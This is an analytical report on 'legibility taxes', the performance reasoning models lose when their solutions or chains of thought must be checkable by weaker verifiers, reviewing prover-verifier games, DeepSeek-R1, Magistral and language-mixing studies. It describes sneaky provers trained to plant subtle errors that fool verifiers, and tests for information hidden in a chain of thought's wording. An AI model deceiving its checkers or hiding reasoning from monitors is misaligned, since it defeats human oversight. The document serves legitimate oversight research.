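# Do measured legibility taxes predict the cost for more capable reasoning models?

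## What a legibility tax is

A legibility tax is the performance lost, or the extra computation used, when a developer requires an AI model to write text that a less capable reader can follow and check. The reader may be a person, a smaller model, or a formal proof checker (a program that accepts an argument only when every step follows by rule). The idea comes from research on supervising AI systems that do work their supervisors could not do themselves. Most measurements so far are of language models that solve problems in mathematics, logic or science by writing out their reasoning.

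To make such a reasoning model, developers start from a language model that has already learned to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of text more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such run by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, earned reward only for a correct final answer and for placing its reasoning and answer between the right markers. Correctness-only training of this kind ignores how the text reads. Over the run, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The reasoning also became longer, and it was hard to read, sometimes switching between English and Chinese within one response.

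The working text is the model's chain of thought, and the solution is what the model presents afterward. Both are ordinary text from the same model. As the programmer Armin Ronacher points out, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models put a marker in front of each so that the surrounding software can separate them. The reward doesn't depend on the wording of either text, so the wording can drift. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives a mild example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated", which means that only owners can merge.

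Two more roles complete the vocabulary. The prover is the model that produces a solution, and the verifier is whoever checks it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, used these roles to give "easy to check" a formal meaning, which they call checkability. It has two conditions:

- Completeness: the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them.
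- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same family could write, including a prover whose training rewarded it for deceiving the verifier.

No neural network meets these conditions perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues look for a verifier that accepts most correct solutions and few wrong ones under a limited set of attacks. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this version of completeness builds accuracy into checkability, because a model that gets some problems wrong automatically fails it. Their version requires only that the verifier accept solutions with correct answers. This is better for measuring a tax, since nobody can work out how much accuracy is lost to legibility if legibility already includes accuracy.

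### The definition

Take a model after correctness-only training and let $A_{\text{free}}(C)$ be its accuracy when it may spend compute $C$ on each problem. Let $A_{\text{legible}}(V, \ell, C)$ be the accuracy of the same model, on the same budget, when its text has to reach legibility level $\ell$ for verifier $V$. The legibility tax is

$$T(V, \ell, C) = A_{\text{free}}(C) - A_{\text{legible}}(V, \ell, C)$$

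The expression has no value until someone fixes all three of $V$, $\ell$ and $C$.

Results for GPT-OSS-120B show why a legibility measurement should specify the verifier. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to grade whether a person could follow the chains of thought behind correct answers to hard questions. GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7 percent. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave partial chains of thought from 12 reasoning models to two much smaller models, with 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, and recorded how often the small models could finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked eleventh at helping the small models. The tests also measure different properties, readability and usefulness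 to a weak model, so the difference in results may not be due to the verifier alone.

Kirchner and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they changed only the size of the verifier. Training went similarly for verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a verifier at one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was strong but legibility was poor. They suspect the results at both extremes are real, but could not rule out badly tuned settings as the cause.

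Legibility comes in degrees, so the level a developer requires matters. Emmons and colleagues grade it from 0 to 4, where a 3 allows an occasional unintelligible phrase and a 4 does not. A developer who accepts a 3 may well face a smaller tax than one who requires a 4. The same choice arises in deciding when to stop a training run. In a study by Kirchner and colleagues, people judging solutions under a time limit did worse on text from the model trained only for correctness than on text from the model before that training. The team notes that it could have stopped the run earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible, though it knew of no principled rule for choosing when.

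The same experiment can yield a tiny legibility tax or a huge one unless the compute budget is specified. On grade-school problems, Kim and Lee's correctness-only solver got 57.0 percent right. Accuracy was 56.9 percent when they added a translator, a second model that rewrites a finished solution in checkable form without changing its answer. A single model doing both jobs got 22.3 percent. The tax is therefore 0.1 percentage points with the translator and 34.7 without it, but the translator needs a second model pass on every problem, so it doesn't fit a one-pass budget. With a two-pass budget, the fair comparison is a solver that also gets two passes, perhaps for a second attempt, but Kim and Lee compare against a solver that runs once.

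The size of a legibility tax also depends on the baseline. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model when other models could continue its partial reasoning and reach the same answer, and separately trained it to keep its answers correct. On a set of 3,259 logic puzzles, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 32.6 percent before any of this training, 35.7 percent after it, and 38.3 percent after correctness-only training instead. The model trained for legibility was therefore 3.1 points above the original model but 2.6 points below the correctness-only one. The three models rank in the same order in six of the paper's eight comparisons. Only the 2.6-point loss counts as a tax under the definition above, because the developer's alternative is to train for correctness without regard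 to legibility.

### Leike's three taxes and the cost in compute

The term goes back to Jan Leike's 2022 post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which Kirchner and colleagues (Leike among them) cite when they call their own result a legibility tax. The post itself never mentions legibility. Its subject is the alignment tax, any additional cost of making an AI system behave as its developers intend. That idea is older: the EA Forum's entry on it lists a 2017 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky and a 2020 talk by Paul Christiano. What Leike added was a division into three:

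- A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning it, such as researchers' time, training compute and payments for human feedback.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one aligned enough to release.

A legibility tax is the performance a model loses when it is trained to be legible. It doesn't include the development costs that this training usually adds. Kirchner and colleagues, for example, alternated between training verifiers and provers over several rounds.

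Leike also proposes measuring a performance tax in compute. If the aligned model needs T percent more compute at the time of use to match the baseline's performance, the tax is T percent. For legibility, this means counting the extra tokens or model calls needed to restore the lost accuracy. Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write, and their number is a rough measure of the compute a response uses. A model that always has to attempt a problem twice and keep the better attempt has a tax of 100 percent. Leike's other example is a model that needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, which he puts at 40 percent. The extra compute is actually 30 percent, because only three of the four attempts are extra.

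Leike finds this version more natural because it can be converted into money. Leike suggests that even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive for a company in a competitive market, while a tax of ten or even a hundred times the original compute might be acceptable for AI systems doing alignment research.

The tax in accuracy and the tax in compute can be very different. Suppose an unconstrained model solves 90 percent of problems and its legible counterpart solves 70 percent. If the legible model's failures were independent from one attempt to the next, and the verifier always recognised a correct solution, two attempts would succeed 91 percent of the time (1 − 0.3² = 0.91). At most one extra attempt per problem would then make up the 20-point loss. But if the missing 20 points are problems the legible model fails every time, no number of attempts recovers them, and the tax in compute is infinite.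 Real failures lie somewhere in between. Legibility can also offset part of the tax by helping the verifier pick the right attempt. In tests by Kirchner and colleagues on batches that were half correct and half incorrect, verifiers from later rounds of training were better at ranking a correct solution first.

### Solutions and chains of thought

Suppose a model is asked for the width of a rectangle that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square metres. Its entire chain of thought might be "w·w+3=40, 5·8 ok, −8 no, 5". A person who knows the problem can just about decode this, although the first equation is wrong because it lacks brackets around w+3. The model could then present a proper solution: let the width be w, so w(w + 3) = 40; rearranging gives w² + 3w − 40 = 0, which factors into (w − 5)(w + 8) = 0; a width cannot be negative, so the rectangle is 5 metres wide.

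A developer can require either text to be legible, and the tax may differ between them. If only the solution must be legible, the model can keep its shorthand in the chain of thought, but it has to write a few more lines and may make a mistake in the write-up. If the chain of thought must be legible, the model has to write out its whole search in plain language, including every dead end. This hardly matters for the rectangle problem. However, DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens per response late in its training, and at that length a plain-language rule might use up much of the token budget before the model reached an answer. Training a model to reason readably may also steer it away from methods that work, a problem that a separate write-up avoids.

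The best-known measurement doesn't separate the working from the solution. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write one text that served as both, and they acknowledge that this may have made the trade-off look worse than it is. In Kim and Lee's summary, the legible model reached 60 percent accuracy and the model trained only for correctness reached 80 percent. That gap is therefore the combined loss in accuracy from making both the working and the solution legible.

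The two kinds of legibility also serve different purposes. A legible solution lets a verifier decide whether the answer is right, but it need not reveal how the model got there. The rectangle write-up would look the same if the model had guessed 5 and worked backwards. A legible chain of thought helps a monitor, such as someone looking for signs that a model intends harm. For that purpose the chain must also be complete, which Emmons and colleagues call coverage and grade separately. A chain of thought consisting of the sentence "The width is 5" would be perfectly legible and have almost no coverage. Even a complete chain can leave unclear how much each step mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) reran a model many times to measure how much each step changed its chance of reaching the right answer. They then trained another model to predict those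 effects from the text, and for correct responses its predictions remained far from the best achievable.

Sullivan and Koller prove that any cap on language drift, the distance between a model's output and human language, lowers the highest reward the model can reach in correctness-only training. They measure drift over the chain of thought and the answer together, and the drift the theorem requires can come entirely from the answers. People sometimes answer wrongly, so a model that never does has drifted from the human pattern even if its reasoning reads like a person's. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a readable chain of thought always lowers performance. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, but reply that on a task people mostly get wrong, human-style reasoning followed by a right answer would no longer mean what it used to mean. That is a reasonable point about hard tasks, but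 it doesn't establish the size of the tax, and they say the theorem leaves open how steep the trade-off is.

### What "more capable" can mean

Predicting the tax for a more capable model requires specifying what has changed. Possible changes include more pretraining, more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, harder tasks, and a wider capability gap between prover and verifier.

More pretraining and more reinforcement learning both raise scores, but they affect a model's language differently. Sullivan and Koller prove that training a model to imitate a fixed body of text limits how far its language can drift, while reinforcement learning on correct answers sets no limit. Pretraining is this kind of imitation, so a model improved through pretraining alone would be less likely to develop a private shorthand than one improved through reinforcement learning.

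Longer reasoning is easy to confuse with more reinforcement learning because the two often increase together. In the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, accuracy and response length both rose over thousands of steps, and both jumped when DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum length. Nobody can tell from that run alone how much of the poor readability came from extra training and how much from longer responses.

Tasks can get harder without any change in the model. The tax probably depends on relative difficulty, meaning how hard a task is for the model attempting it. An old benchmark is easier for a stronger model, so the tax measured on that benchmark might fall even while the tax on the work people give the model stays the same or rises.

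The capability gap can widen because the prover gets stronger or because the verifier gets weaker. Kirchner and colleagues, who define the gap as a ratio of pretraining compute, widened it by shrinking the verifier while keeping the prover the same size. The worry about future models is that the prover will get stronger while the human reader stays the same. The ratio isn't defined in that case, because people have no pretraining compute. Comparisons between finished models have a different weakness, because several factors vary at once. Roytburg and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (−0.39) between accuracy and usefulness to the small models across their 12 models, but those models came from several companies and differed in size, training method and typical length of reasoning. The correlation therefore can't show which of these a developer would have to change to make the next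 model easier or harder to follow.

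## The cost measured on grade-school mathematics

The term "legibility tax" comes from a training experiment that Kirchner and colleagues ran at OpenAI on models from the GPT-4 family and published in July 2024. A training experiment can separate causes that a comparison of finished models cannot. This one found a gap of about 20 percentage points, using one set of grade-school word problems and one training method. Projecting that gap onto a stronger model requires knowing what the method rewarded and what the team compared it with.

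### The game before language models

The method descends from interactive proofs, an idea in computational complexity theory. An untrusted prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a limited verifier that the answer to some question is yes. The conditions of completeness and soundness come from this work, where soundness has to hold against every possible prover. In the classical theory, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises, the verifier is an algorithm that executes every check exactly, unlike a neural network or a person in a hurry.

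Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, replaced the algorithm with a neural network that had to learn how to check. They rewarded this verifier for correctly answering a yes-or-no question, and the prover whenever the verifier answered yes, even if that was wrong. This rewarded the prover for helping the verifier when the correct answer was yes and for deceiving it when the answer was no, so the verifier could rely only on messages it could confirm for itself.

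Whether this game produces anything useful depends largely on the order of play. If the prover has to choose its strategy first, the verifier can adapt and exploit any information in the prover's messages, so the prover does best by sending messages that contain none. If the verifier sees the problem before choosing its strategy, it can fix its answer in advance and never learn to check anything. The game works when the verifier commits to a rule for accepting proofs before it sees the problem, and the prover then does its best against that rule. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria of this version are exactly the complete and sound proof systems. These equilibria take a lot of computation to find, so in their simulations they had the two networks learn side by side. That version can also settle into useless equilibria, such as one where the verifier ignores the prover.

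The simulations were tiny. In one, the verifier had to name the colour of a plus sign hidden in a small red-and-blue image. It had access to only part of the image, with the prover directing it where to look. After training, the team froze the verifier and optimised the prover much further to test whether any message would mislead the verifier. Almost none did, whereas a verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover accepted every false claim.

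No legibility tax could have appeared in these tasks, because the prover always argued for "yes". It never had to choose an answer, so it had no accuracy to lose. Kirchner and colleagues asked a language model to solve a problem and justify its solution in the same text, so its accuracy could fall.

### Training a helpful prover and a sneaky one

Write $x$ for a problem and $\pi(x)$ for the solution that a prover $\pi$ gives. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}$ equals 1 if the solution's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier's score $v$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the family of models to which the prover belongs. In these symbols, the two conditions that Kirchner and colleagues set for checkability are:

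$$\text{Completeness:}\quad \forall x:\ \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x,\pi(x)) = v(x,\pi(x)) = 1$$

$$\text{Soundness:}\quad \forall \pi' \in \mathcal{H},\ \forall x:\ \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x,\pi'(x)) = 0 \ \Rightarrow\ v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$$

In both conditions, correctness depends only on the final answer, so a solution that contains a false step but reaches the right number counts as correct.

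For training data the team took an existing set of grade-school problems and added 100,000 more that ChatGPT had generated, after validating them. Half of the problems went to the prover and half to the verifier, so that the two never trained on the same one. Training then ran in rounds:

1. The team samples solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers right and wrong. The verifier sees pairs of solutions to the same problem and learns to score the correct one higher.
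2. The prover trains against this verifier by reinforcement learning. One model plays two roles, and its prompt determines which. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, join the verifier's training data. Both models go back to their starting weights and the next round begins.

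The prompt for the sneaky role presents deception as a study aid. The model is told to plant a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and warned of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a short summary for general readers, gives examples. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so Shawna is 9 and her father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover multiplied five by nine and got 36. By the third round, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. Every multiplication in the later solution is correct, so a reader who only rechecks the arithmetic will miss the error.

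The exact reward matters for interpreting the tax. For each problem the prover writes a batch of solutions, and $V'$ is a solution's verifier score minus the average for its batch. The reward that worked best was

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer does not fit the role} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

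Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions, the verifier gives them relative convincingness scores of +0.8, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.9, and only the first and third are correct. Their rewards are 0.8, −0.3, −1 and −1, so the correct solution with a score of −0.2 gets a lower reward than the wrong solution with a score of +0.3. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put convincingness ahead of correctness because training converged better that way.

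They also tried a reward that put correctness first, giving every solution whose answer didn't fit its role the same low score. This version is closer to their theory, which proves that a verifier-first equilibrium exists exactly when completeness and soundness hold, provided the reward always ranks role-fitting answers higher and there are no limits on what the prover can write. But training went worse with this reward. The helpful and sneaky provers seem to have quickly drifted into different writing styles, so the verifier could easily tell them apart without learning to check any mathematics. The team ran no human evaluation of this version, so it is unknown whether its legibility tax would have been smaller.

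### What the human judges could check

The comparison model started from the same weights and was trained only to give correct answers. It reached about 80 percent accuracy. Its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible. At around 8,000 training steps, the solutions reached the maximum length and accuracy fell sharply. The team therefore tested human legibility on solutions from 3,000 and 7,000 steps.

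Seventy-five people judged the solutions, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Kirchner and colleagues told them they might not have time to read everything. Half of the solutions they saw were correct, so guessing would score 50 percent. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and left out four people whose performance looked like guessing.

Judges made nearly twice as many errors on heavily optimised solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI. The research paper shows their accuracy only as points on plots, with a scale from 65 to 85 percent. For the error rate to nearly double within that range, judges must have been right on 80 to 85 percent of the starting model's solutions and roughly 65 to 73 percent of the correctness-only ones. They also needed more time to reach a correct verdict. The decline was worst on questions the model itself couldn't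 reliably solve.

With checkability training, judges instead became more accurate and faster from round to round, and by the last round they checked the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's. The helpful prover's own accuracy also rose, but only half as much as it did under correctness-only training. Given Kim and Lee's figures of 60 percent with checkability training and 80 percent with correctness-only training, the starting model's accuracy was about 40 percent. The 20-point difference is therefore the accuracy given up to keep solutions as easy to judge as the starting model's for a person with 45 seconds. Someone with ten minutes might have judged the correctness-only solutions from 3,000 steps well enough, so the legibility tax for that reader could be much smaller.

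The judges' figures and the models' figures also cover different problems. The human study needed one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, so the team dropped any problem that a model always got right or always got wrong in 128 attempts. This removed about a third of the problems in each round, but the accuracy figures of 60 and 80 percent include them. The team probably dropped different problems for a model that is right 80 percent of the time than for one that is right 40 percent of the time, so the judges may have seen somewhat different problems for each model.

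A larger gap is that the main study did not test people on deceptive solutions. The incorrect solutions it used were the helpful prover's honest mistakes. Only an earlier pilot showed people the sneaky prover's work, and the judges caught fewer of its flaws in later rounds. The pilot was weak because it had only ten people, a one-minute limit, and solutions shown in order of training round over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the trend. A separate check, in which GPT-4 graded small portions of each sneaky solution, is consistent with the pilot's result, though. The average portion became more valid over the rounds while the worst portion stayed bad, as one would expect if the flaws were shrinking to a single spot. Meanwhile, the verifier, a small model, became harder to fool. Soundness therefore improved for the verifier but may have worsened for people, and the 20-point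 tax came with greater legibility only in the sense that honest work became easier to judge.

### Changing the size of the verifier

The main runs used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training went similarly with verifiers up to about 1/60 of the prover's compute, but became unstable at 1/10,000. When the verifier was the same size as the prover, the resulting provers were accurate but poorly legible.

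With the verifier at 1/10,000, the prover's writing degenerated. Its answer to the problem about Aliya opens with long filler about "useful notations" and "useful naming conventions", and ends with someone paying 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier this limited may be unable to check the solutions at all, in which case its scores carry little information about correctness. The verifier equal in size to the prover did not become more robust from one round to the next. They suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a model very like itself.

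The team's caveat about badly tuned hyperparameters, the settings researchers fix before training, deserves some weight. The main hyperparameter it tuned was how much of the verifier's data came from each earlier round. It tuned this only for the 1/1000 verifier and reused the value for every other size, which might partly explain why the best results sit near 1/1000.

Among the verifier sizes that worked, larger verifiers resisted attacks better. The team attacked the trained verifiers with new provers that played only the sneaky role, using three different rewards. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's compute. A verifier with 1/1000 remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fourth round.

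A forecast would need a curve of legibility tax against capability gap, which this sweep doesn't provide. The main human study covered only the training run with the 1/1000 verifier. For the equal-sized verifier, the human data come from the flawed pilot, and for the 1/10,000 verifier, the evidence of poor legibility is the text itself. The accuracy curves are similar between 1/1000 and 1/60, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that the accuracy a developer gets isn't very sensitive to the verifier's size. It is unknown whether people found the solutions equally easy to check across that range.

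### Separating the solver from the translator

Kirchner and colleagues also proposed a way around the trade-off. One model would solve the problem without its solution having to be readable, and another would be trained to turn that solution into a readable proof. Kim and Lee, at the Korean university KAIST, built this in 2026. They first trained a solver only for correct answers, starting from Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model released in 2023. This raised its accuracy from 9.6 to 57.0 percent. They then froze the solver and trained a translator from the same starting model.

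The translator plays two roles, like the prover in the original game. A faithful translator $\tau$ receives the problem and the solver's solution $s$ and has to write a convincing version with the same final answer. A sneaky translator $\tau'$ also receives the true answer $y$ and has to argue convincingly for a different one. Their combined reward is

$$R_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, r\big(v(x,\tau(s)),\ \mathbb{1}_{\text{faithful}}(s,\tau(s))\big) + r\big(v(x,\tau'(s,y)),\ 1-\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x,\tau'(s,y))\big)\Big]$$

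Here $r$ is higher for text that fits its role and, among such texts, higher for those the verifier finds more convincing. In the first term, faithfulness to the solver replaces the original game's correctness, so the translator gets no extra reward for re-solving the problem. Legibility training can't damage the solver because the solver no longer changes. Kim and Lee prove that the verifier-first equilibria of this game are exactly the cases where the translator is faithful and the proofs are complete and sound. Their soundness condition is stricter than the original because the verifier must reject every possible wrong solution, including those no model in the prover's family would produce.

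In the practical version of the reward, a translator that faithfully keeps a wrong answer from the solver receives a negative reward, however convincing its translation is. This at least removes the incentive to make the solver's mistakes look correct.

On 1,024 test problems, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, and accuracy fell from 57.0 to 56.9 percent, a difference of about one problem. This improves on a method that loses a quarter or more of the attainable accuracy, but the design almost guarantees this result. The prompt gives the translator the solver's final answer and instructs it to end with that answer, so accuracy would have stayed near 57 percent even if the rest of every translation had been gibberish.

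The legibility tax could instead appear as correct answers whose write-ups the verifier rejects or wrong answers whose write-ups it accepts. Kim and Lee don't report either rate. They do show that the sneaky translator needed more training steps in the second round than in the first to find convincing false proofs, which suggests that the verifier was improving. They ran no test with human readers, and their evidence that legibility improved is sample outputs that became shorter and more structured over the rounds.

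One of those samples gives reason for doubt. A librarian recorded 42 borrowed books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem is to find the total, which is 168. Before legibility training, the faithful translation was wordy but included every step. After eight rounds, it worked out yesterday's 42 and today's 126, then gave the answer as 168 without adding the two numbers. The sneaky translation from the same round had the same two steps but gave the answer as 126. A reader checking line by line would find nothing wrong in either text until the final answer, and could tell them apart only by doing the missing addition. One example can't settle how the translator behaves in general, but it shows that a shorter proof can leave out the step a verifier needs.

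The 22.3 percent comes from a single model that Kim and Lee trained with their own version of the original game. The model started at 9.6 percent, so it gained 12.7 points, about 27 percent of the 47.4 points that correctness-only training added. The model in the OpenAI experiment got about half of the gain from correctness-only training. The two experiments used roughly the same method on similar grade-school problems but produced very different taxes.

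The implementations differed in many ways. Kim and Lee used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, verifier loss and set of prompts. Because training was otherwise too slow, they also normalised the verifier's scores differently and told the sneaky prover the correct answer. They stopped after the fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one. Their models were also small and old by 2026 standards. The verifier, Qwen2-1.5B, had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, so the two were probably much closer in ability than the pair in the main OpenAI runs.

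### What each tax measures

Several features of the OpenAI experiment probably inflate its legibility tax. The team acknowledges what is probably the largest, which is that a single text had to serve as both working and solution. A model can't freely try and abandon approaches if a verifier will score the whole attempt. Kirchner and colleagues say legibility might not reduce accuracy at all if the solution were written up separately.

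Shared weights are another likely source of the lost accuracy. The helpful and sneaky provers were one model with two prompts, and the helpful prover's accuracy dropped toward the end of each round, as the sneaky prover got better at giving wrong answers. The team suspects that sharing weights caused the drop. If so, a developer could avoid it by training two separate provers. Kirchner and colleagues did use separate sneaky provers to attack the finished verifiers, but they don't report training a helpful prover on its own weights throughout.

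The two models also got different amounts of practice at answering correctly. The correctness-only model tried to answer correctly on every attempt, while the other model tried to answer wrongly on about half of its attempts. The second model's rounds ended early, once the sneaky solutions had become as convincing as the helpful ones, and its weights were reset before the next round. The team saw no qualitative difference between rounds that stopped early and rounds that ran to a fixed length, which makes the stopping rule a lesser worry but doesn't address the split attempts. A fairer baseline would have received the same number of attempts at correct answers as the helpful prover did. The reward also ranked some wrong solutions above correct ones, and a different balance between convincing the verifier and answering correctly would presumably have produced a different tax.

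Other features of the experiment make the result hard to apply to other tasks, though they don't make it clearly too high or too low. The team used only one dataset, and describes its problems as relatively easy, with fairly standardised solutions. The starting model had already trained on human-written mathematics, including some of the same training problems, so it began with a readable style that legibility training only had to preserve. Training curves looked similar, however, when the team started from a model without that preparation. Every training problem also had a known answer, which the method needs in order to tell the verifier which solutions are wrong and to reward the sneaky prover for being wrong. As it stands, the method therefore doesn't apply to questions whose answers nobody knows.

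These points suggest that 20 points is nearer the top than the bottom of the plausible range for this dataset and these judges, at least when the errors are honest ones. Kim and Lee's 0.1 points can't serve as the bottom of that range, because the two figures don't refer to the same level of legibility. People tested the OpenAI solutions and found them as easy to judge as the starting model's, but nobody has tested the translations on people. It is also unclear whether a translator would still keep up on harder problems.

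The comparison within Kim and Lee's own experiment has a different problem. Their single model had to write its proof without reasoning first, while the translator worked from a complete solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the low 22.3 percent. The 34.6-point gap between their two methods therefore combines the benefit of separating two goals with the benefit of reasoning first. Testing a single model that reasons freely and then writes a proof, with the verifier scoring only the proof, would help separate these benefits. They list reasoning before the proof as future work.

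## Costs measured on current reasoning models

Neither the OpenAI experiment nor Kim and Lee's used a modern reasoning model. Some studies of modern reasoning models require a model's reasoning to be readable in some respect and compare its performance with that of the same model without the requirement. Others grade the legibility of the chains of thought that finished models happen to write. Only the first kind of study can measure a legibility tax, because grading a finished model's reasoning doesn't show how the model would have performed had its developer ignored legibility.

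### Keeping the reasoning in one language

The requirement with the most published evidence is that a model reason in a single language. After DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, DeepSeek-AI trained its successor, DeepSeek-R1, with a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the chain of thought in the target language}}{\text{all words of the chain of thought}}$$

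An English chain of thought in which 50 of the 1,000 words were Chinese would earn 0.95. DeepSeek-AI added this score directly to the rest of the reward.

DeepSeek-AI measured the effect of the language reward by training a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. Language consistency declined during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed comparably on a mathematics benchmark and slightly worse on a coding benchmark, but *DeepSeek-R1* shows these results only as curves and gives no figure for the loss. Other researchers often cite the result as evidence that readable reasoning reduces performance. Sullivan and Koller, for instance, call it consistent with their theorem. It is weak evidence, because the loss was slight and appeared on only one of two benchmarks, in a model with 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek-AI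 did not publish the same comparison for the full 671-billion-parameter model.

DeepSeek-AI published scores for the full model at each stage of development, but they don't isolate the effect of the language reward. Between DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the final DeepSeek-R1, accuracy fell from 88.1 to 78.8 percent on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, but rose from 77.9 to 79.8 percent on AIME 2024 and from 50.0 to 65.9 percent on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Depending on the benchmark, these scores could suggest a large tax or a negative one. Besides the language reward, the final model's training added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, other data, and rewards for being helpful and harmless. An early version trained on the readable examples scored only 59.0 percent on AIME, which DeepSeek-AI attributes to the small number of examples.

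*Magistral* (2025) describes the gentler pressure Mistral applied to its first reasoning models. In preliminary runs without a language constraint, the models often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The text was coherent, but Mistral considered the mixing undesirable for users. It translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages. During training, a classifier identified the language of the problem, the reasoning and the answer, ignoring formulas and code, and the model received an extra 0.1 reward if all three matched. A correct answer added 0.9, so the model could never increase its reward by giving up a correct answer for consistent language.

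Mistral reports that the language reward nearly eliminated language switching while maintaining performance on reasoning tasks. It gives no figures from a run without the reward, so the claim is hard to check. The nearest available numbers are scores on translated versions of AIME 2024. Magistral Medium got 73.6 percent in English, 69.3 percent in Spanish and 63.7 percent in Chinese, with the other languages in between. Mistral suggests that the language constraint may have contributed to these drops, but also notes that the model it started from showed roughly similar drops. Measuring the tax would require giving the model a Chinese problem and allowing it to reason in English.

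Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, made this kind of comparison on QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. They held the model to one language by blocking tokens from the other as it answered. Making it reason entirely in Chinese lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on a Chinese version of MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, but raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination. Li and colleagues suggest that the model is better at these exam problems in Chinese but still switches to English out of habit.

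The 5.6-point tax therefore applies to a reader who needs the reasoning in Chinese. When the problems were in English, the model mixed languages in only 0.6 percent of its answers, compared with 77.4 percent for Chinese problems, so an English-only rule would have changed very little. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) points to a likely reason for the tax. It used reinforcement learning to train OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on grade-school problems in Chinese. The share of problems the model could solve in both languages rose from 46.4 to 79.7 percent, while the share it could solve only in English fell from 35.8 to 9.9 percent. The paper interprets this as the model learning to handle Chinese problems through its stronger English reasoning. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also found that the mix of languages in a model's reasoning mirrors the mix in its internal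 representations. Much of the tax probably comes from working in a weaker language, so it might be small for a model equally good at both.

The measured loss is also probably larger than it would be for a model trained under the same rule. QwQ-32B-Preview was never trained to reason with half its vocabulary blocked, and such training might have recovered some of the loss. The model's unrestricted language mixing was not optimal either. Li and colleagues raised accuracy by 2.92 points by training a small classifier to predict which language switches would help and using it to steer the model.

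### Replacing the model's own wording

A chain of thought can be in perfectly consistent English and still carry information that a reader would miss. A model might, for example, use a bulleted list in one situation and a numbered list in another, and later rely on that difference. Anthropic tested for this in 2025 with an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as described in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*. The experiment had three steps:

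1. Collect 10,000 of the model's chains of thought that led to correct answers in mathematics.
2. Have an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them.
3. Train one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pretrained base model to imitate the originals and another to imitate the paraphrases.

The two copies scored very close to each other on MATH, a set of competition problems. If the exact wording carried hidden information, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse. The post gives the result only as a plot, but in the discussion below the post, the author estimates that hidden reasoning contributes at most about 7 points. That limit is five times the observed gap, which implies a gap of about 1.4 points. With 1,500 samples per model, a gap that small could easily be chance. Removing the chain of thought altogether lowered the score by more than 50 points.

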